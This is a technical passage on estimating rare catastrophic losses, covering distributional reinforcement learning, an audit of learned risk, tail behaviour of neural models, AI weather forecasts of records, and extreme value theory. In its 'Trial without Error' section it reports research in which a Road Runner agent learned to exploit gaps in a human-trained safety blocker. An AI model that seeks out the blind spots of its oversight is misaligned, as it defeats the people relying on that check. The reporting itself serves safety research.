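In the example, the range is 30, so 100 quantiles guarantee an average error of at most 1.5. The guarantee for CVaR is weaker by a factor of 1/(1−α), because CVaR depends only on the top 1−α share of the distribution, where all the error might be concentrated. At level 0.99, the guarantee limits the CVaR error only to 150, five times the entire range. Guaranteeing a CVaR error of at most 1 would take 15,000 quantiles. This is the worst case, but the 100 stretches of road show that large errors can arise in ordinary problems.

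### Data for the extreme quantiles

Limited data add a separate error. For n independent losses, the large-sample variance of an estimated quantile at level τ is

τ(1−τ) / (n f²),

where f is the probability density of the loss at the true quantile. The share of observations that fall below the true quantile varies from sample to sample, with variance τ(1−τ)/n. Dividing by f² converts that error in probability into an error in the size of the loss. Where losses are dense, a small error in the share moves the estimate only slightly, but where they are sparse the estimate has to move a long way to take in the same amount of probability.

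As τ approaches 1, the factor 1−τ shrinks, which reduces the error, but f² usually shrinks faster, so the error grows overall. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1 and 10,000 observations, the true quantile at level 0.9 is 8.1, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.22. At level 0.999, the true quantile is about 530 and the standard error is about 150. Somavaji and colleagues use the formula to argue against relying on quantile learning alone for rare failures. They fit a Pareto curve to the tail instead, which requires an assumption about the tail's shape.

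The formula does not cover bootstrapping, where the target moves as the agent learns. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, found that after T updates of every state, the error in the worst quantile is of order √(m/T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where m is the number of quantiles. Using 501 quantiles instead of 51 therefore takes about ten times as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Updates pull an extreme quantile less strongly towards its target, but they also make it fluctuate less. The theorem assumes that rewards have a smooth density over a known range, which rules out all-or-nothing gambles, and it bounds the distance to the rounded fixed point rather than to the true distribution.

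An agent can avoid the grid by estimating the transition probabilities and computing the return distribution from them. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under mild conditions, estimating every cumulative probability to within ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples for each state and action. An estimate with an error of ε can assign zero probability to a disaster whose true probability is ε. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% takes a hundred times as much data.

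### An audit of learned risk

In a game, a tester can check a learned distribution directly by saving the game and playing on from that point thousands of times. Prasad did this for QR-DQN, C51 and IQN in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (July 2026). This single-author study mostly covers three small games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, on which Prasad trained 33 agents.

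The audit looked for moments when an agent's two best actions appeared to involve a trade-off, with one better in bad cases and the other better in good cases. Prasad measured its size as the average distance between the two actions' quantiles minus the difference between their means. This measure is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. When it is positive, a risk-averse agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently.

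For each agent, Prasad ranked 2,000 states by the size of the apparent trade-off and examined 49 from across the ranking. In each of the 49, Prasad restarted the game from a saved copy 2,000 times for each of the two actions, made the agent take that action, and then let it play on as usual. Prasad counted a trade-off as refuted if the learned figure was larger than the replays could support at 95% confidence.

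The table shows the share of trade-offs refuted in the top 2% of each ranking, where the agents' distributions implied the largest differences in risk.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

After correcting for the number of tests, Prasad could not confirm any trade-offs in the 1,617 states examined. The correlation between learned and true trade-offs ranged from −0.11 to 0.08 across the nine combinations. For one algorithm, the refuted share at the top was 79% with the real learned figures and 81% when Prasad shuffled them at random among the states.

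The low correlations are weaker evidence against the learned distributions than they appear, because these games seem to contain hardly any real trade-offs of this kind for the learned figures to correlate with. The false alarms are stronger evidence. In some Breakout states where the player had already missed the ball, all 2,000 replays ended with exactly the same return, yet QR-DQN still produced two different, overlapping distributions.

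A separate test used only states where the two actions actually differed in CVaR. For the worst 10% of returns, QR-DQN picked the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, while choosing by the average did so 44% of the time. In Seaquest, QR-DQN picked it 34% of the time, against 63% for the average, and in Asterix it did about as well as chance. Each figure comes from only 27 to 35 states. Prasad found no way to tell in advance in which games QR-DQN would be a good guide to the safer action.

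To check that the audit could detect real risk, Prasad built a corridor in which the agent repeatedly chose between a guaranteed 0.5 and a coin toss with the same average, with the size of the bet visible on screen. The same audit confirmed 97% of the cases, and the correlation with true risk was 0.92, falling only to 0.89 with much smaller bets. QR-DQN can evidently learn risk that is common and visible, though a coin toss is very different from a rare disaster.

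Three repairs failed:

- Training QR-DQN to maximize the average of its worst 25% of returns left 88–98% of the largest trade-offs refuted.
- Averaging an ensemble of five reduced the refuted share from 95% to 81% in Breakout, from 100% to 98% in Seaquest and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but Prasad could confirm only eight trade-offs, all in Breakout.
- Rescaling the learned figures to fit the measured ones worked in the corridor. In the games it avoided refutation only by shrinking the figures until they no longer indicated any real trade-off.

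The false trade-offs were present after 500,000 training steps and remained after 3 million, and agents with higher scores had just as many. Agents that differed only in their random seed mostly showed false trade-offs in different places, which suggests that the trade-offs come from the training process rather than the game.

Prasad also audited ready-made QR-DQN agents for two full Atari games. All 14 of the top trade-offs failed in Breakout, but only 2 of 14 failed in Seaquest. Prasad does not count this as an independent replication because the agents had trained without the random delays that the test used.

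The audit was easy to get wrong. The first version copied the game's random number generator along with the game, so every replay was identical and all risk looked false. The second version used 200 replays and a fixed threshold, and it wrongly confirmed two-thirds of the trade-offs, all of which were noise.

The audit provides only indirect evidence about catastrophes. It compares the risks of two actions, so it would not detect a disaster that both make equally likely. Even with 2,000 replays, there is a 13.5% chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 event. Still, these agents misjudged everyday risks in games they had played for millions of steps, so it would be strange to trust the same distributions further out in the tail.

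### Chance within the data seen

Bellemare and colleagues stress that the return distribution describes randomness in the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about it. A QR-DQN or IQN agent fully trained on 500 plays of the running gamble without a loss puts every quantile at a gain of 1. C51 calculates its probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so it still gives large losses a small probability, but that probability depends on how long the network trained, not on how likely the disaster is.

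With a fine enough grid, a wide enough range and plenty of data, the method can estimate how often known dangers occur, even on routes where the agent has not yet encountered them. The van's agent can estimate the crash risk of a new road that leads to the bridge because it has seen crashes on the bridge. If it had never seen one, the Bellman update would pass a crash probability of zero back to every road that leads to the bridge.

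## Why do learned models underestimate extremes they have not seen?

Learned models often give too little probability to extremes that are missing from their training data, partly because of how people train them and partly because of the networks themselves. A model that generalizes might still do better than an agent that can only pass its own recorded experience backwards. A neural network trained on thousands of moderate storms could in principle predict what a severe one looks like, just as an engineer can calculate the load that would break a beam without breaking it. Weather forecasting provides the best test, because researchers can check forecasts against the actual weather a few days later.

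### What average error rewards

Most models learn by minimizing an average error over their training data. For models that output probabilities, the usual error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a disaster has a true probability p of one in a million, and a model puts it at q, one in 100 million. The model's expected log loss is then above the best achievable value by

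p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)) ≈ 0.0000036.

A model would receive the same penalty for estimating a fair coin's chance of heads at 50.13%. A tiny improvement in forecasting a common event can therefore outweigh a hundredfold error about a disaster. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, penalizes the hundredfold error even less, by about one trillionth. Neither score depends on how much harm the disaster would do.

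Both figures are long-run averages. The disaster has a 61% chance of never happening in 500,000 observations, and if it doesn't happen, the model with the hundredfold error gets the better score.

Changing the score does not solve the problem. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecast matches the true distribution, as is the case for log loss and the Brier score.

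The proof uses a mixture of the true distribution G and a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution F. Far enough out, nearly all the probability comes from F, so the mixture's tail is as heavy as F's however small λ is. But the expected score changes smoothly with λ and approaches the optimum as λ shrinks. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution, and a forecaster mixes in one millionth of a Pareto distribution with exponent 0.9, which has an infinite mean. The forecast then implies an infinite average loss and an infinite CVaR at every level, but its expected log loss is at most about one millionth above the optimum.

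For a cautious agent, the reverse mistake is more dangerous, where the world has the heavy-tailed part and the forecast omits it. The omission matters in only a share λ of cases, so it worsens the forecast's average score by at most λ times a fixed amount. Under log loss, that amount may be infinite, because a normal curve gives extreme losses such tiny probabilities. But this penalty affects training only if the training data contain the extreme losses.

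The theorem still applies when a score gives more weight to large outcomes, since weighted scores can also be proper scoring rules. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and concludes that using such scores to judge tail behaviour has no benefit. However, the theorem concerns limiting properties, such as the exponent of a Pareto tail. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high quantiles and CVaR are easier targets. A suitable score rewards a correct CVaR at a fixed level if the forecaster also reports the matching quantile. But such scores can vary so much that a sample of ordinary size cannot separate good forecasts from bad ones.

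Models also underestimate extremes when they output a single number and have learned to minimize squared error, because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 32°C, such a model will forecast 33°C. It will therefore rarely forecast a record, even when it has correctly detected that one is possible.

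### Light tails from Gaussian noise

Many models represent a distribution by passing random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution through a neural network, whose outputs serve as samples. Normalizing flows, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models all use some version of this method.

Most such networks are Lipschitz, which means that their slope never exceeds some limit K. An input z can therefore move the output at most K × |z| from its value at zero. If we assume for simplicity that the network maps zero to zero, producing an output above t requires noise of size at least t/K. The chance of drawing Gaussian noise that large falls roughly like exp(−t²/(2K²)), which is faster than any exponential in t.

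The table compares the largest tail probabilities a network with K = 100 could produce to those of the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1.

| Loss above | Pareto distribution | Network, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10^22 |

A steeper network could match the Pareto distribution further out, but its tail would eventually collapse in the same way. Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) prove more generally, in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, that a Lipschitz map turns light-tailed noise into light-tailed output in any number of dimensions. They also trained Real-NVP, a normalizing flow, on heavy-tailed data. On a scale where larger numbers mean heavier tails, the data scored 0.81, while the noise and the trained model both scored 0.15.

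*Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) explains this underestimation for networks made of straight-line pieces, which include most common designs. Such a network has a finite number of pieces, so for extreme enough inputs it acts like a single straight line, which can stretch or shift the tail of the input noise but not change its shape. If the noise has a limited range, so do the outputs. When the researchers trained a GAN with uniform noise on data from a mixture of two very heavy-tailed distributions, every sample it generated fell between −15 and 15.

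The obvious fix is to start with heavier-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution and adjusted its tail during training. Huster and colleagues used noise from a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for losses above a high threshold, and matched its tail to an estimate from the data. A single tail setting is too crude when some variables have heavier tails than others, so *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (2022) gives each variable its own.

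Heavy-tailed noise can make training difficult, however, because an occasional enormous input produces an enormous adjustment to the network. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, therefore keep the Gaussian noise and the ordinary network and add one last layer whose slope has no limit. For a positive input z, the layer computes

output = μ + (σ/λ) × [P(|Z| > z)^(−λ) − 1],

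where Z is standard normal noise. The settings μ and σ shift and stretch the output. The layer first works out how rare an input of that size is, then converts the rarity into a power-law loss whose tail weight is λ. The network itself never handles an extreme number. In their experiments this worked better than heavy-tailed noise, especially with many dimensions or very heavy tails.

*Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) addresses the problem by transforming the data before training. Flow matching trains a network to turn noise into data in small steps. The paper's method, Log-FM, first replaces each value x with log(1 + |x|), keeping the sign of x, then trains as usual and reverses the transformation on the generated samples. The logarithm turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, which is much easier to learn. Log-FM outperformed specialized methods on CVaR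 at level 0.99 and on extreme quantiles across 144 test settings with up to 100 dimensions. It was also the only method with no severe failures in 2,880 runs.

Log-FM may still underestimate the probability of events far enough into the tail. Huster and colleagues showed that exponentiating the output of a network with Gaussian inputs gives a lognormal tail, which is heavy but shrinks faster than any power law. In their experiment, a model of this kind undercounted extreme events. The same argument should apply to Log-FM if its network has a limited slope. Good results at quantiles that a benchmark can measure do not show how the tail behaves far beyond them.

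The theorem does not apply to a loss with a known ceiling, such as the 500 in the running gamble. Such a loss has a light tail by definition, so a steep enough network can represent it. But no choice of noise or final layer would help a model learn about that loss from 500 clean plays, in which every loss is the same. The repairs let a network represent a heavy tail, but someone must still specify how heavy that tail is or estimate it from the largest losses on record.

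### Agents that forget their accidents

An agent that has experienced catastrophes can forget what it learned from them. As it improves, it has fewer accidents, so its recent experience contains fewer examples of what to avoid. Further training fits its network to the situations it now meets, and may change how it behaves in dangerous ones.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied this in Atari games. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. For each catastrophe, one agent received a penalty larger than anything it could gain from a whole game. It learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low level above zero.

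To find out why, they examined a second agent, using an automatic blocker that intercepted every attempt to cause a catastrophe. They counted these attempts after the agent had mastered the game, with learning on and off, and with and without randomness in its choice of actions.

| Attempted catastrophes per game | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in choosing actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
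| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Only switching off learning reduced the rate of attempts, which suggests that forgetting caused them. Random choices don't explain them, because removing the randomness while the agent was still learning increased the rate. While the agent kept learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. QR-DQN's highest quantile also falls back between disasters, but less drastically.

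The penalty for each blocked attempt reminded the agent to avoid catastrophes without any harm occurring, whereas an unblocked agent gets that reminder only by causing real ones.

For about four hours, one of the researchers acted as the blocker, watching a new agent play a slowed-down game and replacing each catastrophic action with a safe one. A separate network then learned to imitate those decisions and took over permanently. It was not trained on the agent's later, safer play, so further training could not erase what it had learned. In Pong it stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden area.

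The blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level for extra points, so it had an incentive to find deaths that the blocker would miss. After 16 million frames, an early version of the blocker failed because the agent had learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. Correcting mistakes in the human labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames. With no oversight, the rate was one in 200. Like the agents it supervised, the blocker could recognize only dangers that resembled its examples.

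Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one attempt every 166 observations. The agent was new and had not yet learned to avoid catastrophes. Once it had, it made only about one attempt per 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. The examples needed to make an agent safer therefore take longer to collect as the agent improves.

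### Record heat

AI weather models learn from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three leading models on weather outside the range of their training data. They defined the existing records as the most extreme values from 1979 to 2017 for each location and calendar month. The 2020 data contained 162,751 new heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same event.

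The baseline was HRES, a single high-resolution run of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models mostly forecast temperature and wind better than HRES over all of 2020, but HRES was better for record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records, and they underestimated heat records by an amount that grew almost in proportion to how far the new record exceeded the old one, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the previous maximum.

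Judging models only on days when a record was broken can favour a model that forecasts records too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on cases where the forecasts exceeded the old record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, attribute Zhang and colleagues' result to how the models were compared. The AI models in that study each issue a single forecast. Such models often learn to minimize squared error, which makes their forecast an estimate of the average outcome, while HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same moment, from two AI systems (WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen) and the European Centre's physics-based model, over land in 2022.

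| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the set | Observed records for each record forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The first column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the second covers a lead time of three days. The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the raw physics-based ensemble and forecast about the right number. With a statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble caught as many records as the AI ensembles, but it forecast too many.

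The difference between an average and a single simulation may well explain why the earlier AI models forecast too few records. It explains less well why they fell further short than HRES when records did occur. If HRES were one random draw from a well-calibrated ensemble, it would on average fall short on record days by as much as the ensemble's mean. The direct comparison of ensembles is therefore the more convincing part of the reply.

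That comparison covers only one variable in one year, and the results were mixed when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth instead of the European Centre's operational analysis. The two datasets often disagreed about whether a record had occurred. The AI ensembles again did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but they still missed 50–52% of the records there, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

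Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic AI models to struggle too, because these models learn from the same history. The team is now testing them, according to Physics World. Wessel and colleagues found that AI forecasts of record heat are currently no worse than those of the physics-based ensemble, but their results do not rule out that the AI models extrapolate poorly.

Many of these records were also less novel than the word "record" suggests. A temperature that is unprecedented for London in July can be ordinary in Madrid, and ERA5 covers both cities. A network that applies the same rules everywhere may have been trained on thousands of similar days.

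### Cyclones missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained separate versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. Others were trained without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, either worldwide or in one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They tested the versions on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

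All versions forecast global weather about equally well. The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, although its training data included plenty of weaker ones. But Sun and colleagues found that the model could, to some extent, forecast strong storms in one region after training on them in another, so an unfamiliar location was less of a problem than an unfamiliar strength. The similar global scores also show that a standard measure of accuracy can miss poor forecasts of extremes.

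Newer models do well on cyclones that their developers did not withhold from them. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's ensemble on 41 of the 53 tropical cyclones of 2025, those that enough of each model's forecasts had picked up. For about 90% of these storms, FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places the storm went.

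FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the physics-based ensemble at nearly every lead time, but it tended to forecast maximum winds that were too weak. So did GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. In a separate test on storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had better overall scores around cyclones than the rival model FourCastNet 3 but underestimated their peak winds by more. As with the log-loss calculation, a model can improve its average score while getting the extremes wrong.

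Some of the error may come from the training data. The strongest cyclone winds in ERA5 are too weak, so a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would still underestimate them. FGN and GenCast received further training on the European Centre's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but the models' wind speeds remained close to ERA5's. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, because the recorded winds are too weak even for cyclones that did happen.

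A model can predict most storm tracks well and still do badly on rare ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an older AI model, beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

A model can be more accurate on average but less physically realistic. AI weather models mostly lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances into large ones in the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps lacked the effect but gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that uses one-hour steps came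 closer to showing the effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick the less realistic 24-hour version, which may not be the better guide to weather that nobody has recorded.

### Too much probability for the impossible

The probabilities in a forecast must add up to 1, so a model that underestimates the probability of some events must overestimate that of others. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) examines where the missing probability goes in language models, which assign a probability to every possible sequence of words. Almost every long sentence is rare, and people constantly produce new ones.

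Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so researchers built an artificial language whose sentence probabilities they could calculate. They trained GPT-2 medium on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained other models on a million sentences from that language and tested them on 500,000 new ones.

The models gave the new sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was greater for rarer sentences. They tended to give too much probability to ill-formed sequences rather than to common sentences. The researchers made these sequences by scrambling or otherwise altering real sentences. After about five passes through the training data, GPT-2 medium's estimates for the sentences it had trained on were almost exactly right, while its estimates for new sentences remained too low. More training data reduced the error but did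 not remove it. These models are tiny compared with those of 2026, so the error may be much smaller today.

An agent whose model of the world had this flaw would underestimate the probability of disasters that could happen and overestimate the probability of some that could not. Multiplying all its small probabilities by ten would not fix the problem. The agent would become more cautious, but often about disasters that could not happen, because their probabilities would increase by the same factor as those of the real ones.

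## Can ordinary losses be extrapolated to catastrophic ones?

Someone still has to decide how heavy the tail should be in a network with adjustable tails. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, estimates that heaviness from experience, using large losses to predict very large ones. Flood engineers rely on it when they have fifty years of records and must plan for a flood that happens once in a thousand years. The method assumes that a catastrophe would be a bigger version of losses already on record.

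### The shape of a tail

The agent chooses a high threshold u and keeps only the losses above it. The amount by which a loss L passes the threshold is its excess. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, from the 1970s, establishes that as u rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(L > u + y, given L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, so the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.1 from earlier examples has a ξ of about 0.91. When ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. Multiplying the formula by the share of losses above u, which is easy to estimate, gives the probability of a loss above u + y.

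This family appears because a limiting curve has to keep its form as the threshold rises, and no other continuous family does. If the excesses above u follow the formula exactly and the agent raises the threshold by d, the excesses above the new threshold follow the same formula, with ξ unchanged and a new scale of σ + ξd. This result comes from dividing the chance of a loss above u + d + y by the chance of a loss above u + d.

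The theorem requires that the largest of n losses, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as n grows. Most textbook continuous distributions meet this condition. The running gamble does not, because its worst loss, 500, has positive probability. The agent would also have nothing to fit after 500 clean plays, since no loss would stand out from the rest.

Where the theorem does apply, the fitted curve also gives CVaR at levels beyond most of the data. Write s for P(L > u)/(1−α), which is how many times more common a loss above the threshold is than a loss in the worst 1−α share. For ξ below 1 and a quantile above u, Pérez Mendoza and Godin give

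CVaR at level α ≈ u + σ/(1−ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

with log s in place of (s^ξ − 1)/ξ when ξ is 0. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite, and so is CVaR.

### How much depends on ξ

Suppose 2% of an agent's losses exceed 10, and the excesses have a scale of 5. The table shows what different shapes imply.

| Shape ξ | Chance of a loss above 100 | CVaR at level 0.99 | CVaR at level 0.999 |
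|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 18 | 26 |
| 0 | 3 in 10 billion | 18 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 10,000 | 25 | 67 |

Raising the tail's shape parameter ξ from 0 to 0.4 makes a loss above 100 about 340,000 times as likely, but raises the average loss in the worst 1% of cases (CVaR at level 0.99) by only about a third. A tail fit is therefore much more reliable just beyond the data than far beyond them.

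The agent has to estimate ξ from the excesses. The standard error of the usual estimate from k excesses is about (1+ξ)/√k. Collecting 50 excesses would take about 2,500 losses here, and would give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.3. If the estimate is 0.2, the true value could plausibly be between −0.1 and 0.5. If we keep the scale at 5 for simplicity, the chance of a loss above 100 could then be between zero and 1 in 5,000. Reducing the margin to ±0.03 would take about 250,000 losses.

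Averaging over the possible values of the shape parameter ξ is safer than using only the best estimate. If an agent gives ξ values of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 equal weight, it puts the chance of a loss above 100 at about 4 in 100,000, four times the figure for the middle value. As with the t distribution, uncertainty about a parameter makes the tail heavier.

The agent could lower the threshold to collect more exceedances, but the theorem holds only in the limit of high thresholds, so the agent may then fit the wrong curve. For example, the normal distribution's limiting shape is exponential (ξ = 0), but an exponential curve matched to the worst 2% of normal losses overstates the chance of a loss five standard deviations above the mean by a factor of about 23. A high threshold reduces this error but leaves too few losses to fit.

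Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold automatically, using a statistical test of how well the Pareto curve fits the data above each of 20 candidates between the 80th and 99th percentiles. They caution that passing the test does not prove the curve correct. With few exceedances, many wrong curves would pass, and the test can't assess the fit in the part of the tail that has no data.

### Estimates from before two disasters

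In December 1999, more than 410 mm of rain fell in one day on the coast of Venezuela, almost three times the previous record. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, put the death toll at about 30,000, though other estimates are nearer 19,000. Earlier statistical analyses of rainfall there had given no particular cause for concern.

Those analyses used the largest daily rainfall of each year. A related theorem covers such maxima and uses the same shape parameter ξ, but hydrologists have often fixed ξ at 0, which gives the Gumbel distribution. *A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) attributes this partly to tradition. It fits several models only to data from before the disaster and compares their return periods, or average gaps between events of this size.

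| Model | Return period of the 1999 rainfall |
|---|---|
| ξ fixed at 0, best fit | 17.6 million years |
| ξ fixed at 0, averaged over uncertainty | 2.2 million years |
| ξ estimated, best fit | 4,280 years |
| ξ estimated, averaged over uncertainty | 660 years |
| As above, using daily rainfall | 260 years |
| As above, with two seasons | 130 years |

Estimating ξ instead of assuming it shortened the return period by a factor of about 4,000. Averaging over uncertainty in the estimate shortened it again by a factor of six. The rest of the reduction came from using every day of heavy rain and letting the wet and dry seasons have different tails. Under the last model, the chance of at least one such day in 50 years was about one in three.

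The analysts built the better models after the disaster, when they knew which way the answer needed to move, so the final figure of 130 years is less impressive than a forecast would have been. But most of the improvement came from dropping an unjustified assumption, which they could have done in 1998. Historical accounts also describe one or two severe flash floods or landslides per century in the region since the 17th century, which should have cast doubt on an estimate in the millions of years.

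In 1998, Hurricane Mitch sent about 4,000 million cubic metres of water into Lake Managua in Nicaragua, more than double the previous maximum. Sisson and colleagues calculate that an inflow this large has a return period of about 820,000 years if they fix ξ at 0, but 311 years if they apply the same correction, estimating ξ and averaging over its uncertainty.

This kind of caution can greatly increase the estimates. For San Juan in Puerto Rico, 35 yearly rainfall maxima gave an estimated ξ of 0.24 with a standard error of 0.20. The estimated once-in-a-century rainfall was 232 mm under the least cautious model and 416 mm under the most cautious. The once-in-a-thousand-years estimates were 312 mm and 1,404 mm, and hydrologists objected that the cautious models' extreme levels were physically unrealistic. A known physical limit on rainfall would resolve the dispute, but Sisson and colleagues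 advise against imposing one unless its value is certain.

An upper limit estimated from data can be too low, as it was for the heatwave that struck the Pacific Northwest of North America in June 2021. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), the heatwave caused between several hundred and more than a thousand excess deaths. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) describes two studies that fitted an extreme value distribution to station temperatures from before 2021. The hottest temperatures of 2021 were above the upper limit of the fitted distributions, so the heatwave was impossible under those models.

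A negative ξ is reasonable for temperature, because physics limits how hot the air can get, but a short record gives little information about where that limit lies. Suppose a station's yearly maxima have a scale parameter of 2°C. If ξ is −0.2, the limit is 10°C above a typical yearly maximum, but if ξ is −0.3, it is only 6.7°C above. Several decades of data can't reliably distinguish the two values. One of the studies avoided the contradiction by including the 2021 temperatures in a new fit, which may help to estimate the chance of a repeat but couldn't have helped to estimate the risk beforehand.

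A climate model produced temperatures as far above average as those of the 2021 heatwave, but only about once in 100,000 years. *Extremes on Rewind* explains that past heatwaves in the region had similar conditions, such as a ridge of high pressure, sinking air and wind blowing from the land towards the sea, but in 2021 several of these reached exceptional strength together. A list of past maximum temperatures does not show how those conditions combine.

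Both disasters are well known partly because the estimates failed badly, so they don't show how often tail fits fail. A 100,000-year event at one place is also less surprising than it sounds, since one should occur about every century among 1,000 independent regions. Likewise, an agent that faces many different risks should expect some of its tail estimates to fail.

### Tail fits inside a learning agent

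A reinforcement learning agent can estimate a tail in the same way, using its own episodes as the record. Somavaji and colleagues add a Pareto tail to distributional reinforcement learning. In their actor-critic method, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the distribution of returns. For each state and action, the critic uses ordinary learned quantiles up to a threshold level η. Above η, it uses a generalized Pareto curve with ξ and σ specific to that state and action.

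During the Bellman update, the agent draws a share η of the possible future losses from the ordinary quantiles and the remaining 1−η from the Pareto curve. The agent can therefore consider losses larger than any it has seen. The paper proves that the curve reduces the variance of the estimated extreme quantiles and reports better results than other risk-averse algorithms on a range of benchmark tasks.

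The estimates can still be wrong despite their lower variance. The agent fits the Pareto curve to excesses drawn from its learned quantiles, not directly to observed losses. The curve has nothing to extrapolate from if those quantiles contain no disaster, and it will extend any false risks they contain of the kind Prasad found. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the paper's motivating example, in which the agent takes 50 steps and sometimes loses 100 on a step. The total loss is therefore always a multiple of 100, with a positive probability of the maximum, 5,000.

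In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an agent maximizes its reward while keeping a high quantile of its total cost below a cap. The agent calculates this quantile from a Pareto curve fitted to the costs above a threshold. Earlier methods mostly capped the average cost, which can stay within the limit even when individual episodes often exceed it.

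Extreme episodes are scarce, so the agent also replays them more often during training, with a priority that depends on how far out they lie on the fitted curves. It also reuses episodes from earlier versions of its policy, reweighted to account for the change in its behaviour. Gao and colleagues report that their method had significantly fewer violations during training than rival methods and achieved competitive rewards.

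Their threshold, however, is the average cost. In a symmetric distribution, half of all episodes would lie above it, and the theorem gives little reason to treat half the distribution as a tail. The method may still work well where episodes near the cap are common enough to learn from, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting the method for events much rarer than those in training.

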